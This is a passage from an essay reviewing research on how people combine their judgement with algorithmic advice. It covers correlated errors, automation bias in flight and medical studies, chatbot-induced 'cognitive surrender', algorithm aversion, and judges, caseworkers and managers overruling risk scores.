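To estimate *ρ*, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people or two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. By the formula, a second judge of the same kind adds about 8% in strength, and one of the other kind adds about 20%. A person and a network of similar accuracy could therefore outperform two people or two networks. The study made this comparison rather than testing for synergy. A statistical model combined the answers, so no person had the final say.

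The gain shrinks when one partner is much stronger. For a stronger judge of strength *s* and a weaker one of strength *w*, the square of the pair's strength is

(*s*² + *w*² − 2*ρsw*)/(1 − *ρ*²).

When *w* = *ρs*, this equals *s*², and the weaker judge adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.4, a person four-tenths as strong as the machine therefore adds nothing, even if a computer combines their opinions perfectly. As machines improve, more people will come close to this point, unless they know something the machine doesn't.

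One likely mistake in combining opinions is to count the same evidence twice. Say an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is fraudulent, and then finds an undeclared deposit that quadruples the odds of fraud from 1:4 to 1:1, a 50% chance. She then sees a high fraud score. If the score is high because of the same deposit, she has learned nothing new. But if she treats it as separate evidence of equal weight, she will raise the odds to 4:1, an 80% chance, which is enough to suspend payment even under the cautious threshold of 75%.

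Amin and colleagues study a decision-maker who always double counts the evidence she shares with the machine. They measure overlap as the share of the machine's evidence that she already has, and the quality of her evidence and the machine's by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. When the overlap is below one half, advice from even a weak machine improves her decisions. Above one half, advice from a weak machine makes them worse, because the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new evidence.

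In every case, a strong enough machine does better without her. If her own evidence is as precise as the background knowledge she starts with, the model gives these results:

| Overlap | When the pair beats both partners |
|---|---|
| One quarter | Until the machine is about 2.6 times as precise as the person |
| One half | Until it is about 1.4 times as precise |
| Two thirds | Only when it is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise |
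| Three quarters or more | Never |

These figures hold only if she never learns to discount the overlap. If she knew exactly how much of the score came from the file in front of her, seeing the score could only help her.

She would also have to know how good the machine is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses a person who knows only that the machine's advice is at least somewhat informative. If the machine's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from hers, she can be sure that giving its advice a little weight will help. If they tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of this only when her own judgement is poor enough, or the machine is reliably good enough, to make up for the overlap.

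They then compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's and found that the errors had a correlation of 0.963 on questions about future events and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments. I put little weight on the first figure. Two forecasters who say 50% to every yes-or-no question will have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached their forecasts in different ways, because on each question both are off by the same amount in the same direction.

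Byun and Wilder prompted the model to reason as a contrarian in the experiment forecasts. Its squared error grew by about a quarter, but the correlation between its errors and people's fell to −0.338 and the combined forecast improved. The improvement was small, and only this one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative. Still, the result is a reason to consider more than solo accuracy when choosing an adviser.

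If an agency tries to avoid these problems with a fixed rule that turns the officer's and the machine's probabilities into a yes or no, the rule will in some situations do worse than the *less* accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, assuming that both are calibrated, so that 30% of the cases to which either gives a 30% chance turn out positive.

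This result concerns the worst case, so a rule fitted to an agency's own records may still do well for years. Peng and colleagues also identify an arrangement that does have guarantees, in which one partner steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors. An officer works in roughly this way if she overrides the fraud score only when she has learned a decisive fact that the score doesn't reflect.

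### Freestyle chess

The best-known example of people and machines beating machines comes from chess. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which players could consult a computer. Later, freestyle tournaments allowed any mix of humans and chess programs. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament that included grandmasters with their own programs. Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill in directing their computers to examine particular positions in depth.

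At that time engines still misevaluated some kinds of position, especially those where the consequences lay many moves ahead, and a good player could recognise these positions. Engines have since improved, and a player who overrules a modern one will usually make the move worse. The arithmetic of overrides still roughly applies, although choosing a chess move isn't a yes-or-no decision. People can still help by preparing openings and deciding where the engine should spend its time. It is now hard to tell how much this adds, because nearly every game in top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over a single move, ends in a draw.

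## Why do people accept machine advice that is wrong?

When a fraud score is wrong, a welfare officer who uses it can make two kinds of mistake. She makes an *error of commission*, acting on wrong advice, if she suspends an honest claimant's payment because the score is high. She makes an *error of omission*, missing a problem the machine didn't flag, if she pays a fraudulent claim with a low score and doesn't notice the forged payslip in the file. Errors of omission are harder to trace afterwards because claimants don't appeal when they are paid.

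Neither mistake proves over-reliance, since she might have misjudged the same claim without a score. To measure the advice's effect, researchers have to compare people who saw it with people who judged the same cases without it. Suppose 70 of 100 officers follow a wrong score on a difficult claim, and 40 of another 100 make the same mistake without seeing a score. The score then accounts for about 30 of the 70 errors.

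The harm from wrong advice is how far it lowers people's accuracy below what they achieve alone. A common shortcut exaggerates this harm by comparing their accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with right advice. If officers are right 60% of the time alone, 85% with right advice and 45% with wrong advice, the harm is 15 points. The shortcut gives 40 because it also counts the 25 points they gained from right advice.

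### Simulated flights

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. In all, a hundred events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, required them to press a button.

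Half of the students had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. It stayed silent for six of the 100 and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the computer could fail in both ways and that the gauges were always right.

Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events, so the difference is a fair measure of the computer's effect. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and almost a quarter of students followed all six.

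The computer still helped more than it hurt. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students gave 83.0 correct responses with it and 71.9 without it. On the other 12 events, they gave about 5.6 with it and 11.8 without it, judging from the totals. Overall, the computer raised the score from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100, almost exactly the 88 it would have scored alone.

Professional pilots made similar errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots on simulated flights saw a false message announcing an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but almost all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

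In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey linked automation bias to *complacency*, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. They argued that both are largely problems of attention, and that complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks to attend to. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners.

### Why people don't look, or look and still agree

The students might have disbelieved the gauges or never looked at them. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine being a pilot whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other is failing. She told them how reliable each source was, varying the figures. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator hadn't looked at the gauges.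 The evidence is indirect, though, because choosing between two percentages on paper is much easier than watching several displays at once.

On average, the students in the simulator underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But students who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today compares this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In a second experiment, pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

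*Anchoring* affects people who do examine the case themselves. An officer who reads a file without a score might put the chance of fraud at 20%. If she sees a score of 80% first, she may start from there, find reasons to come down, and stop at 60%. Some movement towards the score makes sense if the score contains information she lacks. It is anchoring if she would move just as far towards a score she had good reason to think worthless. The score may also change how she reads the file, so that a deposit she would have taken for a loan from a relative now looks like hidden income.

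Time pressure should make both problems worse, since an officer with ten seconds per claim has no time to look further or to move away from her starting point.

She may also follow advice that she believes to be wrong, because she fears the blame for overriding it. Let *q* be the probability, in her view, that the advice is wrong. Let *F* be the blame she expects if she follows it and it turns out wrong, and *V* the blame if she overrides it and it turns out right. Overriding is the safer choice for her only if

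*q* > *V*/(*F* + *V*).

If her manager treats a mistaken override as four times as bad as a mistaken agreement, a caseworker has to be more than 80% sure that the machine is wrong before she overrides it. If she is only 70% sure, she will suspend a claimant she believes to be honest. Telling her about automation bias won't change this, because she has already noticed the error.

### What a check is worth

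The remaining reason people accept wrong advice is that checking saves less money as the machine improves. Suppose a wrong decision costs $500 and a careful check catches 60% of the machine's errors. At 90% accuracy, one recommendation in ten is wrong, so a check prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × $500 = $30. At 98% accuracy, it prevents 0.02 × 0.60 × $500 = $6. If the officer's time costs $30 an hour, the agency should spend at most an hour on a check in the first case and 12 minutes in the second.

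Even this calculation overstates the value of checking, because it ignores correct recommendations that she overturns by mistake. If she overturns 5% of them, at $500 each, these mistakes cost an average of $22.50 per check at 90% accuracy and $24.50 at 98%. The net value of a check is then $7.50 at 90% accuracy and minus $18.50 at 98%. She may also catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

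In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua formally models this idea with a recruiter who can rely on a machine or make the effort to check, which guarantees the right answer. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking reduces her payoff by 0.1. If the machine is right 85% of the time, checking raises her chance of being right by 0.15, so she always checks and is always right. If the machine is right 95% of the time, checking would raise her chance by only 0.05, so she never checks and is right 95% of the time. The better machine therefore lowers her accuracy from 100% to 95%, even though it raises her payoff from 0.9 to 0.95.

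The model depends heavily on the assumption that checking always works, which Dell'Acqua makes for simplicity. He tested the model's predictions on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on the candidate's mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he could score every decision. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had advice from a system that was right in about 75%, about 85% or all of the cases. He told them how accurate their system was and paid a bonus for accuracy.

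Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system, and opened more of its sections. This fits the model. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, the results imply that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the worse system and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two systems is statistically significant only on a measure that also counts how confident the recruiters were. Collins also points out that one system was described to recruiters as having performed "well" and the other "very well", and this wording may have influenced their effort.

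His conclusion is nearly the opposite of Dell'Acqua's. The better system would have scored 85% alone, and the recruiters who used it lost more than ten points by overriding it, so on the whole they rejected too much advice. The experiment is decent evidence that people try less hard with a better machine, but it doesn't show that the recruiters would have done better by accepting less of its advice.

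### Bias or good sense?

Someone who skips a check isn't biased if an honest calculation shows that the check isn't worth the time. She will sometimes accept wrong advice, and those errors will look careless afterwards, but avoiding them would have taken more time than it was worth.

But this calculation uses the machine's average accuracy, and she often knows more about the claim in front of her. If the file shows a deposit that the claimant has already explained in a letter, the chance that this score is wrong may be 40%, even though the system is right 98% of the time. A check is then worth $120. Skipping a 12-minute review is reasonable when the claim is ordinary, but it is much less reasonable not to look briefly at the file to see whether it is.

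Her incentives may also differ from the agency's. Checking takes up her time, while the $500 loss may fall on the claimant. If she has a target to meet and never hears about her mistakes, skipping checks is sensible for her and bad for everybody else. That is a reason to change the target rather than blame her for being biased.

Skitka's students are a harder case. Their gauges were on the same screen and always right, so checking them took perhaps a second. But the students were taking part for course credit, so they had little to lose, and they also had a joystick task that needed constant attention. If those with the computer had sensibly shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target better than those without it. They didn't, and they reported working just as hard. The pilots are a clearer example of bias because they broke a rule that they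 endorsed about an hour later.

Nor do people always check when they are the ones at risk. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. (Some may have assumed that the experimenters would keep them safe.)

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause for errors that have many. An officer who misses a forged payslip in a claim the machine didn't flag may have assumed that the lack of a flag meant the claim was sound, or she may have read the payslip carefully and been fooled. More training in scepticism would help only in the first case.

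### Doctors with planted errors

Medical experiments show that wrong advice can mislead people with years of training. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. All the radiologists saw suggestions, so these gaps combine the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. Experience seems to have helped the radiologists, although Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

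*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training in AI protects doctors from accepting wrong advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

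Three physicians, who didn't know which group was which, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

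These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the raw difference of 11.6 points implies a drop of about 23 points on the cases with wrong advice. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

The trial shows that wrong advice could still mislead these physicians after the course. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the difference between the groups may be that one had good advice on six cases and the other on only three.

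Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that any wrong information would have had this effect, whether from a machine or a person. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken referral note may also settle on the wrong diagnosis. Testing this would require a group that received the same wrong suggestions from a human colleague. If that group also scored about 73%, the trial would have measured the effect of bad information in general, and "automation bias" would be the wrong name for it. If it scored higher, the difference would be due to the machine. Comparison with an unaided group would show how much harm the wrong suggestions did in either case.

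A hospital deciding whether to buy a system may not care much what the error is called, since the patient gets the wrong treatment either way. But the source of the advice affects how far the damage spreads. A colleague's mistake reaches the few doctors who read the note, while a flaw in a widely used model can reach thousands of them on the same day.

### Cognitive surrender

Some of the best measurements come from puzzles, because researchers can easily test the same questions with and without advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which means deliberately giving a tool part of a job, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

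Their three experiments at the Wharton School used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people are tempted to say ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and, with equal confidence, the tempting wrong answer to others.

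In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
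| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

(For the second experiment, the last two columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, which is why the gap is so wide.)

In the first experiment, access to a chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points on puzzles it got wrong. People consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles, so if access had no effect on the rest, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points. When they did consult it, they followed its wrong answer about 80% of the time, but many would have given the same tempting answer without help.

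Following the chatbot's wrong advice may have been reasonable. Someone who gets 46% of these puzzles right has good reason to defer to a chatbot she expects to be right 90% of the time, and nobody had told her that this one was wrong on about half of them. People still did slightly better overall with the chatbot than without it. In the unpaid group of the third experiment, accuracy was 49.6% with the chatbot available and 42.4% without. In the group with payment and feedback, the advantage disappeared, with accuracy at 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without.

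More worryingly, people with access to the chatbot in the first experiment rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. The chatbot users' confidence didn't fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. An officer who feels surer after reading a score is less likely to open the file, however good or bad the score is.

Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong advice about as often with a 30-second limit (72%) as without one (75%), which was not the effect they had expected. But time pressure made a difference when people rejected the advice. In an analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure who received a wrong answer from the chatbot rejected it and solved the puzzle in only 6% of cases, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 14%. Time pressure seems to have reduced their ability to find a better answer more than their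 willingness to disagree.

Payment and feedback did make people more selective. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 20%, but still followed more than half. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones. Since everyone in that group got both payment and feedback, the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Feedback seems more likely to have made them selective, because it let them discover how often this chatbot was wrong.

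## What happens when judges, caseworkers and managers can overrule a score?

Feedback can also make people too reluctant to follow a model's advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to use it, even though it forecast better than they did.

In the first experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer and used eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how the students had ranked on an MBA course. Some people first practised on 15 students and saw their own errors. Others saw the model's errors, or both their own and the model's, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

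The model's forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by about 27, so betting on themselves cost people about 40 cents. Even so, people who had seen the model's errors were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors made no significant difference to people's confidence in themselves. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride doesn't fully explain it.

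Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds) and let them guess again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The measure was the *weight on advice*:

(final guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess).

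People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from a person. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first estimated 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, to 152. In another experiment, 88% of people preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

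The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the earlier experiments who hadn't seen the model's mistakes were also fairly willing to use it. Willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement is the alternative, as the drop from 88% to 66% shows, and on expertise. The 70 American national security professionals who answered Logg and colleagues' forecasting questions largely ignored advice from any source. When an algorithm's advice was available, they forecast less accurately than lay people did.

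Whether people accept a machine's advice also depends on what is being decided. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need to treat the case as unique. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud and resist it for job interviews and diagnoses. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, across 440 results on consumers.

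A judge or caseworker meets most of the conditions for algorithm aversion, because she is an expert, compares the score with her own opinion, and is deciding about an individual. She will also see the score err, but mostly when it is too low. A judge who follows a low score will probably hear about it if the defendant commits a crime, but if she follows a high score and jails a man who would have caused no trouble, nobody will find out that the score was wrong.

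### Does a small adjustment count as control?

One way to get people to use a machine's advice is to let them change it a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 288 people forecast how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They could use a model that they knew missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Because people's own forecasts were worse than the model's, the groups that could adjust it also made smaller errors than the group that could not.

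The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second experiment, 47% chose it when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to ten percentiles, 71% by up to five and 68% by up to two. People limited to two percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

Letting people adjust a forecast by at most two percentiles mostly just reassures them. Even someone who always moved the forecast the full amount in the right direction would cut the average error only from 17.5 percentiles to about 15.5. A welfare officer with a similar limit could adjust the fraud score in every case, but almost never by enough to change a decision. If she found a forged payslip, she could raise a score of 30 only to 32.

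Comfort can still be useful, because it gets people to use a model that is better than they are. But it also increases their trust, which would be harmful with a bad model. In a third experiment, 30% of people who had been able to adjust the model in one round accepted it unchanged in the next, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

Some people in the first experiment could overrule ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% of them chose to use the model, nearly the same share as among those who could make only small adjustments. An agency could therefore allow full overrides in a limited number of cases and still expect staff to accept the system, although a fixed quota would cause problems in a month with many real exceptions.

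### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and whether he has to post bail. A *pretrial risk score* estimates the chance that, if released, he will miss a court date or be arrested again. It typically uses his age, the charge, his earlier arrests and convictions, and whether he has missed court before.

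Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, built a risk score from the records of 47,141 released defendants, 29.8% of whom had missed court or been rearrested. Given one randomly chosen defendant from that group and one from the rest, the score would rank the first as riskier 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is about as accurate as the scores that American courts use, so judges have many errors to correct if they can identify them.

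Researchers can't easily tell whether she does, because they see outcomes only for the people she releases. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score and she releases 70, of whom 14 (20%) miss court. Nobody knows what the other 30 would have done. If she noticed something about them that the score leaves out, perhaps half would have missed court. If she picked them arbitrarily, only about six would have, and she jailed about 24 people who would have come to court.

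Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way round this using arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Some judges there are more lenient than others, but they receive similar mixes of cases. Say one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70. The researchers could take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 20 an algorithm ranked riskiest as if it had jailed them, and compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. Both groups had actually been released, so the researchers would know what happened to everyone in them.

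The algorithm chose better than the judges. By the study's main estimates, it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. Both figures rely on the stronger assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The judges' clearest mistakes involved the 1% of defendants the algorithm ranked riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

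Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to imitate the judges, and it outperformed them too. This suggests that inconsistency caused much of the judges' error. The judges saw things that the data didn't contain, such as how a defendant behaved in court, but reacting to these things seems, on balance, to have made their decisions worse.

One objection is that a judge may release a risky defendant because the defendant has a job or children, not because the judge misjudged the risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan studied this problem, also with New York data. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, he estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Many judges could still have good reasons for decisions that look wrong in the data.

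### When judges receive the score

Judges in Kentucky, unlike those in the New York study, saw a score and could overrule it. The state made risk assessment mandatory in 2011, and *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compared bail decisions before and after. In the months after the mandate, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020), but more than half of this gain had disappeared by early 2016. The total number of people released rose only slightly, because many defendants had previously paid their bail and gone home anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

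The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations. That doesn't establish that they were wrong to ignore them. A comparison over time also can't fully separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes in Kentucky's courts.

Albright, an economist who studied the same reform, separated the effect of a score's prediction from the effect of the recommendation that comes with it. Kentucky's judges received the same risk predictions throughout her study period, but the recommendations attached to them changed. Judges set lenient terms more often when the system recommended leniency, even though they had learned nothing new about the defendant, likely because the recommendation protected them from blame if the defendant reoffended.

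In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges' overrides improved decisions. They compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 people, and 12 of them miss court or are rearrested. If the algorithm would release 80 with 10 such cases, her overrides have made the decisions worse. The release rates have to match because otherwise a judge who prefers to release more people would look like a bad predictor. The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers used the records of more lenient judges to estimate how often those people would have missed court or been rearrested.

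In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% made better and fairer decisions than the algorithm, which an average over the whole court would hide. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events. The estimates depend on the extrapolation from lenient judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between judges.

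### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest design comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly determined in which cases the judge received a risk score. Random assignment partly solves the problem of missing outcomes, as these invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group show:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, no misconduct | 700 | 720 |
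| No cash bail, misconduct | 100 | 110 |
| Cash bail, outcome without it unknown | 200 | 170 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well without cash bail. If the judge correctly spares 20 more of them in the second group, she must be demanding unnecessary bail from 20 fewer. But she also spares ten more people who then miss court or commit a crime, so on balance she makes ten more correct decisions with the score. This calculation doesn't require guessing what any particular person would have done.

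*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, applied this reasoning to about 1,900 first arrests in the trial. Giving judges the score did not significantly change how often their cash bail decisions were correct. Following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. The score also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

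The Wisconsin and New York studies tested different kinds of score, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a flexible algorithm to several hundred thousand local cases, while Dane County used a simple points system built for courts around the country. The Wisconsin result also comes from a single county, whose judges may have been unusually good. Still, it is a reason not to cite the New York figures as evidence for a different score.

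### Scores, race and gender

A score that treats two groups alike can still widen the gap between them if people respond to it differently for each group. Green and Chen tested this with 1,156 online participants, who each read 40 short profiles of real defendants and estimated the risk that they would miss court or be rearrested. Some participants also saw the score. The researchers measured its influence in nearly the same way as weight on advice, where 0 meant that participants ignored the score and 1 meant that they adopted it.

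When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. If people put the risk at 30% on their own and the score was 50%, the typical estimate would rise to 40% for a Black defendant but only to about 32% for a white one. When the score was lower than people's estimate, the score tended to reduce estimates more for white defendants, but this gap was much smaller and mostly not significant.

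These participants weren't judges. Black defendants in the sample also averaged 4.6 prior arrests and white defendants 2.2, so people may have found a high score more believable for Black defendants for reasons other than race. Profiles identical except for race would have given a cleaner test.

Kentucky judges were more likely to disregard a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if he was Black, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. They apparently found the same risk label reassuring for white defendants but worrying for Black ones. Yet Stevenson found that the state's reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. Judges may still have overridden recommendations in biased ways, but the evidence that this widened the overall gap is mixed.

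People can also narrow a gender gap that the machine creates. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, who search a database of CVs and contact suitable candidates. Since 2023 a system has recommended 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters may ignore the list. The researchers divided a woman's chance of being chosen by a man's, so that 1 means parity. Across 58,765 jobs, the ratio was 0.699 for the system's top recommendations, 0.813 when recruiters ignored the list and 0.854 when they looked at it and then kept searching.

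Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is fairest. But recruiters chose whether to use the list, and their choice tended to depend on the job's difficulty and industry. The system's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters looked at them, and the published averages imply roughly 0.68 for the others. So the first set of jobs was probably closer to parity to begin with, which could account for much of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854.

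A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the list, the candidates they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the system's top picks. The recruiters did not see names, photographs or genders. Perhaps they valued qualities in a CV that the system had learned to underrate. However, the ratio measures parity relative to everyone in the database, so a vacancy for a plumber will produce a low ratio even if the recruiter treats every applicant fairly.

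### Wrong scores in child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on the county's records about the family. The score estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves a worker's decision not to.

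A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) treated this as an accidental experiment and compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones, which the researchers recalculated. Workers had changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

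The call workers had information besides the score, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had information besides the machine's advice, but the call workers' job required them to use it. They had heard the allegation, which the score didn't include. They could also look up the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history of reports would have looked odd. Workers who suspected an error could discuss it with a supervisor, and they were used to making these decisions without a score.

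The study doesn't prove that workers recognised the errors. A worker who gives every score moderate weight and relies mainly on the call and the file will also depart more often from wrong scores, because her own evidence points towards the right one. That is arguably just as good, since it protects against faults that nobody notices. A more serious limitation is that the study used the corrected score as its benchmark, so it could show that workers stayed closer to what the tool should have displayed, but not that more children were safe as a result.

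The workers' discretion also reduced a racial gap. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that the share of reports investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points between Black and white children if the tool alone had decided, compared with nine points under the workers' decisions. The smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because some of the extra investigations under the tool alone might have been justified.

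### Managers who overruled a job test

Employers have a problem similar to the judge's, since they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red by their likely performance, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Turnover was expensive for these companies, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed.

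The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. The researchers then counted exceptions, cases where a manager hired an applicant rated yellow while one rated green was available.

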